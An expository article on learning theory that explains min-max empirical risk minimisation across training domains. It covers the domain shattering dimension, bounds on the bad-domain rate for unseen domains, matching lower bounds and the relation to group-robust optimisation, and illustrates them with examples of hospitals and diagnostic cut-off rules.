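# Min-max empirical risk minimisation over training domains: guarantees on unseen domains and the link to group-robust optimisation

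## What does it mean to choose the hypothesis with the smallest worst-domain error?

Min-max empirical risk minimisation, or min-max ERM, is a rule for choosing one predictor from data that come from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or demographic groups. The rule scores each candidate predictor by its error on the source where it does worst, and selects the candidate with the lowest score. The more common practice is to pool the data and select the candidate with the smallest average error. The two rules can select different predictors. Much of the interest in the min-max rule concerns sources that supplied no data.

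The standard motivation comes from medicine. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, describe diagnostic tools that well-funded research centres build on their own patients and that work less well elsewhere. Some causes are technical, such as the batch of chemicals a laboratory uses on its specimens. Others are differences in diet, environmental exposure or genes. This loss of accuracy is called the Harvard-Stanford problem, and it does no immediate harm as long as each centre uses its own tool on its own patients. But doctors at a rural clinic with no data have to use a tool built elsewhere, and they need some reason to think it will work.

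### Domains, hypotheses and errors

A domain, written D, is a probability distribution over labelled examples (x, y). In the case of a hospital, x is what the doctors record about a patient, and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A hypothesis h is a function that takes x and returns 0 or 1. The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the choosing, selects from a fixed set of these functions, the hypothesis class H. The error of h on D is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example:

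err(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], where (x, y) is a random draw from D.

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows D. What the learner has is a sample of m examples from D, and the share of them that h gets wrong is the empirical error:

êrr(h, D) = (number of the m examples with h(x) ≠ y) / m.

Learning theory usually assumes that the m examples are independent draws from D, but even then a sample can mislead. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty and a visitor who happens to taste only bad ones. The visitor may conclude that no papaya is tasty, and will then be wrong about 70% of them. Guarantees in this field therefore include a failure probability, δ, to allow for an unrepresentative sample.

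Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects the hypothesis in H with the smallest empirical error. When the data come from n domains D₁, …, Dₙ, the simplest approach is pooled ERM, which runs ERM on all the examples together. This minimises the average of the n empirical errors, weighted by the number of examples from each domain. Suppose a city hospital supplies 9,000 records and a rural one 1,000. A hypothesis with error 0.05 on the city records and 0.50 on the rural records has a pooled error of 0.095. Pooled ERM selects it over a hypothesis with errors of 0.10 and 0.15, which has a pooled error of 0.105.

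Min-max ERM keeps the domains apart. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, write the rule as

ĥ = arg min over h in H of [ max over i = 1, …, n of êrr(h, Dᵢ) ].

For each hypothesis h, the method computes the n empirical errors, one per training domain, and keeps the largest. It then returns the h for which this largest error is smallest. In the two-hospital case, the largest errors are 0.50 and 0.15, so the method chooses the second hypothesis. The size of a hospital's data set no longer affects its weight, but it still affects how reliable its error estimate is.

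The rule needs no error threshold, except to judge whether the result is good enough. It returns a hypothesis even if every hypothesis in H has a large error on some domain, in which case the smallest worst-domain error is also large. Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore assume that H contains at least one hypothesis with a tolerable error, say 0.3, on every domain. They assume nothing further about how the domains resemble one another.

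### An average can hide a failure

Dwork, Hu and Shao give a toy case with two hypotheses, which shows how the rules come apart. Call them A and B.

| Hypothesis | Error on one half of the domains | Error on the other half | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Pooled ERM selects B, because B's pooled error of 0.25 is less than A's 0.3. Min-max ERM selects A. B makes no errors on half of the domains, but its error on the rest is 0.5, the same as random guessing on a yes/no question.

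A health service that wants the fewest wrong diagnoses overall, with patients spread evenly over the domains, should choose B, which makes five fewer errors per hundred patients. The case for A rests on the judgement that an error of 0.3 on a domain is tolerable and an error of 0.5 is not. If τ is the highest error that counts as acceptable, then with τ = 0.3, A fails on no domain and B fails on half of them.

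An average error of 0.25 may mean an error of 0.25 on every domain, or no error on three quarters of the domains and an error of 1 on the rest. Pooled ERM cannot distinguish these cases, because minimising the average error over domains is the same as minimising the error on a single mixture of them, where it no longer matters which domain each example came from.

The difficulty is smaller when the average error over domains is very low. If the average is 0.003, fewer than 1% of the domains can have an error above 0.3, since otherwise those domains alone would raise the average above 0.003. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most when the best available hypothesis is only moderately good, which is presumably usual when one predictor has to serve many populations.

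### Why a good score on the sample is not enough

The comparison of A and B assumed that their true errors were known. In practice, the learner sees only empirical errors and chooses a hypothesis because its empirical error is low. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical error of a hypothesis fixed in advance approaches its true error as the sample grows. This guarantee does not cover a hypothesis that the learner picked after looking at the data.

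A hypothesis that guesses at random, with a true error of 0.5, gets ten test examples all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. If 2,000 such hypotheses guess independently, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 86%. ERM will then select a hypothesis that makes no errors on the ten examples, but its true error may still be 0.5.

Uniform convergence is the property that excludes this. It holds when, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

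|êrr(h, D) − err(h, D)| ≤ ε for every h in H at once.

Because the bound covers every hypothesis, it covers whichever one the learner chooses. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee, but cautions that the probability 1 − δ describes the procedure before the data arrive. Concluding that a particular hypothesis probably has a low true error because it scored well on a particular sample requires a further step of reasoning that the theorem does not contain.

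The required sample size depends on how varied the hypotheses in H are. For a finite class that contains a perfect hypothesis, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that log(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every hypothesis with no mistakes on the sample has a true error of at most ε. With 2,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 106 examples, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds seven more.

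Most useful classes are infinite, so the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count of hypotheses. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Rules of the form "ill if the blood reading is at least c" have d = 1, although there are infinitely many cut-offs c. A single patient can be labelled ill or healthy by changing the cut-off, but if two patients have different readings, no cut-off labels the lower one ill and the higher one healthy. Rules of the form "ill if the reading lies between a and b" have d = 2, because they can label two patients with different readings in all four ways, but with three patients none can label the outer two ill and the middle one healthy.

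Dwork, Hu and Shao rely on the standard result that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for uniform convergence on a single domain. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples. The formula gives no finite bound when the VC dimension d is infinite.

### Two levels of sampling

A learner with several domains faces sampling error both in which domains it sees and in which examples it sees from each domain. The simplest model treats the domains as independent draws from a meta-distribution P, a probability distribution whose outcomes are whole domains. More examples per domain do not make up for having too few domains, or vice versa.

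A million records from one hospital fix the error of every cut-off rule at that hospital almost exactly, but they give no information about how much hospitals differ. One record from each of 10,000 hospitals gives an excellent estimate of a hypothesis's average error across hospitals, but cannot distinguish a hypothesis with error 0.25 at every hospital from one that is always wrong at a quarter of the hospitals and always right at the rest. Both produce about 2,500 mistakes scattered over the 10,000 hospitals. With one record per hospital, each hospital's empirical error is either 0 or 1, so every hypothesis that makes even one mistake has a largest empirical error of 1, and the min-max rule cannot rank these hypotheses.

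The same division appears in older theory. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) reviews a bound on how far the estimated average error over domains can lie from the true average. One part of the bound shrinks only as the number of domains grows, and another part shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows. Replacing n domains of m examples each with one domain of nm examples generally makes the bound worse. The result concerns the average error, not the largest, but the two sources of uncertainty are the same.

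To isolate the upper level in the example of A and B, suppose the learner knows the exact error of both hypotheses on each observed domain, and a domain drawn from P is equally likely to come from either half. Min-max ERM then picks the wrong hypothesis only if all n observed domains come from the half where B is perfect. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for n = 10.

Pooled ERM, by contrast, chooses A only if more than 60% of the observed domains come from B's bad half. This happens about 17% of the time with ten domains and about 2% with 100. More domains make the min-max rule more reliable but make pooled ERM more likely to choose B.

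The 2⁻ⁿ figure is somewhat optimistic because the example has only one B. Suppose instead that H contains A and 2,000 other hypotheses, each of which is perfect on its own randomly chosen half of the domains and has error 0.5 on the rest. The earlier arithmetic applies again, with domains in place of examples. After ten domains, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of the 2,000 looks perfect on all of them, and min-max ERM will then prefer it to A. The learner therefore needs a form of uniform convergence over domains as well as over examples, and Dwork, Hu and Shao prove a theorem that provides it.

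### Three meanings of "unseen"

Domain generalisation is the field that studies these questions. Wang and colleagues define its goal as learning, from several training domains, a predictor with small error on a test domain whose distribution differs from every training distribution. Because the definition requires only that the test distribution be different, any guarantee needs a further assumption about where the test domain comes from. At least three such assumptions are in use.

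On one reading, the unseen domain is a fresh draw from P, the same meta-distribution that produced the observed domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao work in this setting. The argument is statistical, with the observed domains as a random sample of all domains, and what comes out is a statement about most domains:

Pr[err(ĥ, D) > τ] ≤ γ, where D is a new draw from P.

The left-hand side is the bad-domain rate of ĥ, which γ bounds. An individual clinic may still be one of the bad domains.

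On another reading, the unseen domain is a new mixture of known groups. For example, a new clinic might treat the same kinds of patient as the training hospitals, but in different proportions. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its parts, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If a hypothesis has errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three groups, its error on any mixture of them is at most 0.3. This argument does not require a meta-distribution, and it underlies group DRO, a method for training neural networks to minimise the largest group loss. A low average error does not give the same guarantee, since B has an error of 0.5 on a mixture made up only of its bad domains.

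Finally, the unseen domain may be arbitrary, in which case Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu point out that no absolute guarantee is possible. If all the observed populations are identical and the new one is very different, data from even a very large number of observed populations give little reason to expect success on the new one. They instead offer a comparative guarantee that, on any new domain, the learner should do about as well as the worst hypothesis not ruled out by data from the observed domains. This guarantee is weak if some of those remaining hypotheses do badly on the new domain.

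It is not always obvious which reading fits a given application. Wang and colleagues illustrate domain generalisation with a predictor that learns from sketches, cartoons and paintings and must then classify photographs. Photographs are not a mixture of these styles, and it is hard to regard the three styles as a random sample from a population that includes photography. Similarly, if the observed domains are all research hospitals that agreed to share their records, the statistical argument may well cover the next research hospital to join, but it covers a rural clinic only if P could have produced one.

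## Why can a low worst error on observed domains carry over to unseen ones?

A hypothesis that fails on many domains is unlikely to succeed on every domain in a large random sample. If min-max ERM finds a hypothesis that succeeds on all the sampled domains, this is evidence that the hypothesis fails on few domains overall. But min-max ERM searches through many hypotheses, and some bad ones may succeed on every sampled domain by chance. The guarantee for unseen domains comes from a bound on how often that happens.

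### A finite list of hypotheses

Suppose H is finite and the learner knows the exact error of every hypothesis on each observed domain. A hypothesis passes a domain if its error there is at most τ. A hypothesis with a bad-domain rate above γ passes a random domain with probability less than 1 − γ. Because the n observed domains are independent draws from P, such a hypothesis passes all of them with probability less than (1 − γ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−γn).

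There are at most |H| such hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them passes all n domains is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound, so it is at most |H|e^(−γn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives

γ = ln(|H|/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that passes all the observed domains has a bad-domain rate of at most γ. This is the earlier bound for a finite class, with domains in place of examples. For 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and 200 domains, γ = ln(20,000)/200, or about 5%.

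For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the same calculation gives ln(20)/200, or 1.5%. The other 3.5 percentage points are the price of searching.

The earlier example had 2,000 hypotheses, each perfect on half of the domains. The chance that at least one of them is perfect on every observed domain falls from 86% with ten observed domains to at most 3% (2,000/2¹⁶) with 16.

The argument uses min-max ERM only in its last step. If some hypothesis in H passes every observed domain, then the hypothesis that min-max ERM selects, which has the smallest worst error, also passes them all, so the bound applies to it.

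Ruling out lucky passes takes far fewer domains than estimating every bad-domain rate. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recall the standard result that estimating the expectations of M bounded functions to within ε takes on the order of (log M + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. Estimating the bad-domain rates of 1,000 hypotheses to within five percentage points this way takes about 2,100 domains, compared with 200 to rule out lucky passes.

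### What the margin does for an infinite class

The formula gives no bound when H is infinite. But if a gap separates clearly acceptable errors from unacceptable ones, an infinite class can sometimes be treated as finite.

Suppose each rule classifies a patient as ill if the reading is at least c. Suppose also that readings at every hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that a patient is actually ill exactly when the reading is at least t, where t varies between hospitals. A cut-off c between 0 and 10 then has error |c − t|/10. Let τ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, and suppose the learner has found a cut-off with error below 0.15 at all 200 observed hospitals.

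Rounding this cut-off to the nearest half unit changes its error by at most 0.025 at any hospital. The rounded cut-off therefore has error below 0.175 at every observed hospital, and error above 0.175 wherever the original has error above 0.2. The union bound now has to cover only the 21 cut-offs 0, 0.5, 1, …, 10, with 0.175 as the threshold. It gives a bad-domain rate of at most ln(21/0.05)/200, or about 3%.

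Rounding the cut-offs works because two nearby cut-offs have nearly the same error at every hospital. Hypotheses cannot in general be rounded this way, because two rules that agree on almost all patients at one hospital may disagree on most patients at another. A general proof therefore has to group hypotheses by their errors on the sampled domains and measure how many different groupings are possible.

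### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao introduce such a measure. H shatters a set S of domains, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every subset E of S there is a hypothesis h in H with

err(h, D) < τ − α for every D in E, and
err(h, D) > τ for every other D in S.

The domain shattering dimension G is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. It is defined like the VC dimension, but with domains in place of inputs and "good" or "bad" in place of the labels 0 and 1. An error between τ − α and τ counts as neither.

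In the hospital example, suppose hospital A has t = 5 and hospital B has t = 7. With τ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, an error below 0.15 is good and an error above 0.2 is bad.

| Cut-off | Error at A | Error at B | Verdict at A | Verdict at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | good | good |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | good | bad |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | bad | good |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | bad | bad |
| 3.3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | neither | bad |

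The cut-offs 6, 4, 8 and 10 produce all four combinations, so the class shatters A and B. It cannot shatter three hospitals, because a cut-off that is good at the hospitals with the lowest and highest t lies within 1.5 units of both values, and therefore of any t between them, so it cannot be bad at the middle hospital. Therefore G = 2. If the values of t differed by less than half a unit, no cut-off could be good at one hospital and bad at another, and G would be at most 1.

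G therefore depends on both the hypotheses and the domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao give an extreme case in which all hypotheses agree on every input that appears in any domain. All hypotheses then have the same error on any given domain, however complex the class is on other inputs, so G is 0 and the learner does not need to observe any domain.

The fat-shattering dimension, an older measure for real-valued functions, looks similar. It applies here because each hypothesis defines a function that maps a domain to the hypothesis's error on it. A class fat-shatters k domains if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_k such that, for every way of marking the domains "high" or "low", some hypothesis has an error at least half a margin above rᵢ on each domain i marked high and at least half a margin below rᵢ on each domain i marked low. The thresholds can take any value and can differ between domains, whereas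 the definition of G uses the single threshold τ.

This freedom makes the fat-shattering dimension too large for the purpose. Suppose there are 20 hospitals, and for each of the 2²⁰ possible sets of hospitals, H contains a hypothesis with error 0.05 on that set and 0.2 on the rest. With every threshold at 0.125, H fat-shatters all 20 hospitals at a margin of 0.15. But if τ = 0.3, every hypothesis is acceptable at every hospital, so the learner can pick any of them, and G = 0.

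Dwork, Hu and Shao also avoided the older measure because the known results about it lost a constant factor in the margin. Alon and colleagues (2026) have since removed this loss for estimating averages, but the objection about thresholds remains.

### The theorem for min-max ERM

Theorem 4.1 of Dwork, Hu and Shao replaces ln|H| in the finite-class formula with a term that depends on G. It has three conditions:

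- The n observed domains are independent draws from P.
- For every hypothesis and every observed domain, the estimated error is within ε of the true error.
- Some hypothesis h* in H has error at most τ − α − 2ε on essentially every domain of P, meaning all domains except a set of probability zero.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the domains, the hypothesis ĥ that min-max ERM returns satisfies

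Pr[err(ĥ, D) > τ] ≤ C · (G log² n + log(1/δ)) / n,

where D is a new draw from P and C is a constant that is the same for all problems. The number of labelled examples per domain does not appear, because it matters only through ε.

### How the proof works

The first step shows that ĥ does well on the observed domains. If τ = 0.3, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, then h* has a true error of at most 0.21 on every observed domain, so all its estimated errors are below 0.23. Min-max ERM returns the hypothesis with the smallest worst estimated error, so the estimated errors of ĥ are also all below 0.23. Its true errors on these domains are therefore below 0.25, which is τ − α.

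Dwork, Hu and Shao compare the estimates domain by domain, as if the estimate for ĥ were no higher than the estimate for h* on each domain. Min-max ERM does not ensure this. It selects a hypothesis with estimates of 0.2 and 0.2 over one with estimates of 0.1 and 0.22, even though the selected hypothesis has a higher estimate on the first domain. Comparing the worst estimates, as above, fixes this step and gives the same conclusion.

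The next step turns each hypothesis h into a function f on domains:

- f(D) = 1 if err(h, D) > τ
- f(D) = 0 if err(h, D) < τ − α
- f(D) is undefined otherwise.

A partial concept is a function that may be undefined at some points, and a total concept is one that is defined everywhere. A class of partial concepts shatters a set of points if it produces every pattern of 0s and 1s on them, with no undefined values. The VC dimension of this new class is therefore G.

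The function that corresponds to ĥ is 0 on every observed domain, and the proof has to show that it is rarely 1 on a new one. The rest of the argument uses only these functions, not labels or predictions, so the theorem also covers regression and problems with more than two classes.

We say f is a false pass if it is 0 on all n observed domains but 1 on more than a fraction γ of the domains in P. We need to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the class contains no false pass. A direct union bound fails because the class may be infinite. Counting patterns of 0s and 1s over all the domains in P also fails, because there may be infinitely many domains.

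The standard remedy is to imagine a second sample of n domains, often called a ghost sample because nobody collects it. If f is 1 on more than 5% of P and the ghost sample has 200 domains, then f is 1 on more than five of them with probability at least 94%. So when there is a false pass, some function is very likely to be 0 on the whole real sample and 1 on more than γn/2 domains of the ghost sample. The proof only needs this to happen at least half the time. It is then enough to show that such a function exists with probability at most δ/2.

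The argument now involves only 2n domains. Drawing two samples of n domains is equivalent to drawing 2n domains and splitting them at random into two halves. Suppose a fixed pattern has six 1s among 400 domains. The chance that all six are in the ghost half is less than 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6%. In general, the chance that a fixed pattern has no 1s in the real half and more than γn/2 in the ghost half is at most (1 − γ/4)ⁿ. The remaining step is to bound the number of patterns.

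For total concepts, the Sauer-Shelah-Perles lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n points, where n is at least d, instead of all 2ⁿ possible patterns. Counting patterns does not work for partial concepts. For example, there are 2ⁿ functions on n points that are either 0 or undefined at each point, but the class of these functions has VC dimension 0 because none of them ever takes the value 1.

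A single total concept, the one that is 0 everywhere, agrees with all of these functions wherever they are defined. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, therefore bound the size of a disambiguation, which is a set of total concepts such that every partial concept in the class agrees with at least one of them wherever the partial concept is defined. They prove that a disambiguation of size n^(O(d log n)) always exists.

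Their proof can be described as a guessing game. A player goes through the n points in order and guesses the value of an unknown partial concept at each. If the concept has a value at that point and the guess is wrong, the player is corrected. Otherwise, the player gets no feedback. Before each guess, the player takes the remaining candidates with value 0 at the point and those with value 1, counts the sets of points each group can shatter, and guesses the value of the group with the larger count.

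Each mistake at least halves the number of sets that the remaining candidates shatter. There are roughly n^d such sets at the start, so the player makes at most O(d log n) mistakes. Since there are only two values, a wrong guess reveals the right one, so the list of rounds with mistakes determines the entire game. The corrected guesses form a total concept that agrees with the unknown concept wherever the latter has a value. The number of total concepts needed is therefore at most the number of possible lists of mistakes, which is n^(O(d log n)).

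In the hospital example, G = 2, and the two samples together have 400 domains. The class shatters at most 80,201 sets of domains, so the player makes at most 16 mistakes. This leaves about 10²⁸ of the 10¹²⁰ conceivable patterns.

A union bound over these patterns completes the proof. If f is a false pass that shows up in the ghost sample, the matching total concept is also 0 on the real half and 1 on more than γn/2 domains of the ghost half. Undefined values don't affect this, because f has none on the real half and only its 1s matter on the ghost half. Let N be the number of total concepts. The union bound suffices if N(1 − γ/4)ⁿ ≤ δ/2, which holds once γ is of order (log N + log(1/δ))/n. Since log N is of order G log² n, this gives the theorem's bound.

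The logarithm is squared because the concepts are partial; the lemma for total concepts would give only one factor of log n. Alon and colleagues (2021) show that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no disambiguation of polynomial size, so this kind of count cannot be improved in general. This limits the proof method but does not show that learners need the extra domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao's lower bound does not contain the log² n factor.

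A comparison with geometry also leaves open whether the bound can be improved. In geometry, a net is a set of points that includes at least one point from every large set in some family. The proof's central lemma is that a random sample of domains is a slightly relaxed net: whenever f is 1 on more than a fraction γ of P, the sample contains a domain where f is 1 or undefined. Alon and colleagues (2026) discuss nets with this sort of margin and cite a recent extension of the classical net theorem to partial concepts, which appears to need only one logarithm. But proving that a small net exists would not be enough here, because the learner does not choose the domains.

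The theorem also gives loose numerical bounds. For the cut-off rules with 200 hospitals, the inequalities in the proof give a bound above 100%, which is uninformative, and getting the bound just under 5% takes about 20,000 hospitals. Rounding the cut-offs gave 3% with 200 hospitals, but only because every hospital had the same spread of readings. The theorem doesn't require that condition, and its main use is to show how the bad-domain rate scales with n and G.

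### Why this does not contradict the failure of ERM

Alon and colleagues (2021) emphasise that ERM fails for partial concepts, which seems to conflict with the theorem. Their simplest example has an even number n of points and a class of partial concepts, each of which is 0 on half of the points and undefined on the rest. The VC dimension is 0, and always predicting 0 makes no errors, but the function that is 0 everywhere is not in the class. A learner that must return a member of the class has to guess where the unknown concept is defined, and it will get a constant fraction of those points wrong unless it has seen on the order of n examples.

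They also construct a class of VC dimension 1 for which every substitute class of total concepts has some ERM rule that fails to learn the original class.

The two results are consistent because they treat undefined values differently. Alon and colleagues count an undefined value as a mistake. In the domain problem, an undefined value means an error between τ − α and τ, which is acceptable on a new domain. Dwork, Hu and Shao's lemma bounds the probability that f is 1, and they note that it would be false for the probability that f is 1 or undefined.

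The same example works for domains. Suppose P is uniform over 1,000 domains and the learner knows each hypothesis's error on the observed domains exactly. H contains a hypothesis h* with error 0.2 everywhere and, for every set of 500 domains, a hypothesis with error 0.2 on that set and 0.28 on the rest. After the learner observes ten domains, many of these hypotheses tie with h*, and min-max ERM may return one of them. Its worst observed error is 0.2, but its error is 0.28 on about half of all new domains.

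With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.05, this outcome is acceptable, and G = 0. With τ = 0.25 and α = 0.04, the errors of 0.28 count as bad, G rises to 500, and the theorem gives no useful bound from ten domains. A low worst error therefore carries over only in a weaker form, because when the error is below τ − α on every observed domain, the theorem guarantees only that it is at most τ on most new domains.

The same difficulty arises in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026), which bounds the Rademacher complexity of partial concepts, a measure of how well a class can fit random labels. The bound is of order √(d/n), just as for total concepts, but it does not imply uniform convergence. The usual argument relies on flipping an example's label to turn a concept's mistake into a correct answer and vice versa. This fails where a partial concept is undefined,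 because the concept is wrong whichever label the example has.

### What the theorem assumes, and what it does not promise

It matters a great deal that the observed domains are drawn independently. Suppose the 200 observed hospitals belong to five chains, and hospitals within a chain are identical. A hypothesis that fails at 5% of chains succeeds at all 200 hospitals with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. With 200 independent draws, the probability would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

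The assumption that H contains a universally good hypothesis is also strong, because that hypothesis must have a low error on essentially every domain of P. Suppose every hypothesis has a large error on the same 1% of domains, perhaps because those hospitals record their diagnoses unreliably. The theorem then does not apply. A sample of 200 domains has an 87% chance of including at least one of these hospitals, in which case min-max ERM may choose a hypothesis mostly by its error at the unreliable hospitals.

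Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee low error on any particular domain. If one kind of rural clinic makes up 1% of P, a hypothesis can fail at every such clinic and still satisfy a 5% bound on the bad-domain rate. The theorem also does not guarantee that ĥ achieves the lowest possible error on each domain. The guarantee could hold even if ĥ had an error of 0.3 at a hospital where a hospital-specific rule had an error of 0.01.

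### Any hypothesis that passes will do

The proof uses the min-max rule only in its first step, and the remaining steps hold for all hypotheses in H at once. The bound therefore holds for any hypothesis in H with true error below τ − α on every observed domain, whatever method produced it.

Min-max ERM does not need an error threshold. A learner who knew τ, α and ε could instead take the first hypothesis whose estimated errors were all below τ − α − ε, but setting this threshold too low would rule out every hypothesis, and setting it too high could admit a needlessly bad one. With min-max ERM, if h* meets the theorem's condition for some pair of values of τ and α, then ĥ passes the threshold test for that pair.

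The same ĥ therefore has many guarantees, one for each suitable pair of τ and α. Dwork, Hu and Shao point out that raising τ and α by the same amount never increases G, so a looser standard of acceptable error gives an equal or smaller bound on the bad-domain rate, as in the example with 1,000 domains.

The theorem holds for a threshold τ fixed in advance. A learner can safely choose among ten thresholds after seeing the results by listing them beforehand and applying the theorem to each with failure probability δ/10. In the finite-class formula, this adds ln(10)/n to the bound, or 1.2 percentage points with 200 domains.

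A hypothesis does not even have to pass every observed domain. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu consider all hypotheses whose error exceeds τ on at most a fraction φ of the observed domains. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such hypothesis h satisfies

Pr[err(h, D) > τ + α] ≤ φ + C(√(φa) + a), where a = (G log²(2n) + log(2/δ)) / n.

Here the margin lies above τ, and G is the domain shattering dimension at threshold τ + α with margin α/2. When φ = 0, the bound has the same form as in Theorem 4.1. When φ is positive, the bad-domain rate can be as high as φ however many domains are observed, but a few unreliable hospitals no longer invalidate the guarantee. The proof is similar, except that it must rule out functions that are rarely nonzero on the real sample but equal 1 noticeably more often on the ghost sample.

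Both theorems bound the bad-domain rate of each passing hypothesis separately. As Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu note, this does not mean that, on most new domains, every passing hypothesis works. Twenty of them could each fail on a different 5% of the domains, and then every new domain would have at least one hypothesis that fails on it. A clinic drawn at random from P has at most a 5% chance of a bad result if it adopts one of the twenty before anything is known about its own patients.

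## How many domains must be observed?

Theorem 4.1 bounds the bad-domain rate for a given number of domains n. Someone planning a study needs the reverse: the number of domains that brings the bad-domain rate down to an acceptable γ. For G of at least 1, solving the bound for n shows that min-max ERM gets there once n is of order

(G log²(G/γ) + log(1/δ)) / γ.

Halving γ roughly doubles this number, as does doubling G when G is large. Raising the confidence level increases it less, since lowering δ from 5% to 0.05% adds only ln(100), or about 4.6, to the numerator.

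This many domains are enough for one method. Another method might need fewer, depending on how much a learner can infer about unobserved domains.

### Guessing at unseen clinics

Suppose 80% of P consists of ordinary hospitals where every hypothesis in H is always right. The other 20% is made up of 20 rare clinics, each with probability 1%. Each rare clinic treats one type of patient whom no other clinic sees, and either all of its patients have the disease or none do. H contains all 2²⁰ combinations of answers for the 20 types. Then G = 20, because a hypothesis can be right or wrong at each rare clinic independently of the others.

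A learner can predict correctly at the rare clinics it has observed but, if both answers were equally likely beforehand, will be wrong half of the time at those it has not. After n domains, the expected share of rare clinics missing from the sample is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected bad-domain rate is 10% × 0.99ⁿ. Any algorithm needs 69 domains to bring this rate down to 5%, and more patient records from the clinics already in the sample do not reduce that number.

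By the finite-class formula, 338 training domains are enough for min-max ERM to have a bad-domain rate of at most 5% with probability 95%.

### The general lower bound

Dwork, Hu and Shao show that almost any hypothesis class and family of domains is close to a problem of this kind. Their Theorem 4.4 adds a few domains to the family, because not every family is such a problem on its own. For example, if each rare clinic came in only one version, G would still be 20, but a learner that knew the family could give the right answers without observing anything.

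The construction starts from G domains D₁, …, D_G that H shatters and pairs each with a new domain

D′ᵢ = (1 − λ)D₀ + λ(¬Dᵢ), where λ = (τ − α)/(1 − τ).

Here ¬Dᵢ is Dᵢ with every label flipped, and D₀ is a domain on which every hypothesis in H has zero error. Such a D₀ exists if all hypotheses in H agree on at least one input. A hypothesis in H with error e on Dᵢ has error λ(1 − e) on the copy D′ᵢ. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, λ is 2/7, which gives the following errors.

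| Error on Dᵢ | Error on D′ᵢ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 0.15 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.35 | 0.186 | 0.350 |

Every hypothesis has error at least (τ − α)/(1 − α), which is 0.222 here, on at least one member of each pair. The same bound holds for functions outside H, because any mistakes they make on D₀ only add to their error on the copy.

The dilution with D₀ keeps the problem solvable. Without it, a hypothesis with error 0.35 on Dᵢ would have error 0.65 on the flipped copy, and H might contain no hypothesis that works. With it, any hypothesis with error above 0.3 on Dᵢ has error below 0.2 on D′ᵢ. Because H shatters the original domains, it contains a hypothesis with error below 0.2 on all the chosen domains, whichever member is chosen from each pair. The assumption of a universally good hypothesis therefore holds for every choice, so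 it doesn't help the learner identify the real one.

Suppose we make the choice for each pair by flipping a fair coin. P gives the G chosen domains a total probability of 4γ, split equally, and gives the rest to D₀. If more than half of the chosen domains are missing from the sample, the learner has to guess at them, and with probability at least 1/2 its hypothesis has error at least 0.222 on at least half of the missing ones. Those domains have total probability greater than γ under P. A learner that succeeds with probability above 3/4 must therefore see at least half of the chosen domains with probability above 1/2. A sample of n domains contains at most 4γn of them on average, so n ≥ G/(16γ) by Markov's inequality.

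There is also a chance of (1 − 4γ)ⁿ that the sample contains nothing but D₀. This chance can be at most 2δ, which supplies a term in log(1/δ). Together the two parts give

γ = Ω((G + log(1/δ)) / n),

where Ω means "at least a constant times", as long as the right-hand side is below a constant. The bound covers every algorithm, including one that knows each observed domain exactly and may return a function outside H. It matches Theorem 4.1 apart from constants and the factor log² n.

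Enlarging the family is a minor limitation, since it adds at most G + 1 domains and leaves G unchanged. The restriction on the threshold is more serious, because the lower bound holds only for thresholds below 0.222, whereas Theorem 4.1 guarantees an error of at most 0.3.

The construction cannot show that observing domains is necessary at an error threshold of 0.3. In the table, no error on a diluted copy can exceed 0.286, so a hypothesis with error below 0.2 on all of D₁, …, D_G passes every domain in the construction at that threshold. A learner that knows the family can choose such a hypothesis without observing any domain. For a general class, the theorem therefore shows that about G domains are necessary for an error close to the best achievable, but leaves open whether they are necessary for an error of 0.3. In the rare clinics example, all errors are 0 or 1, so for some classes a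 number of domains proportional to G is necessary at any threshold between 0 and 1.

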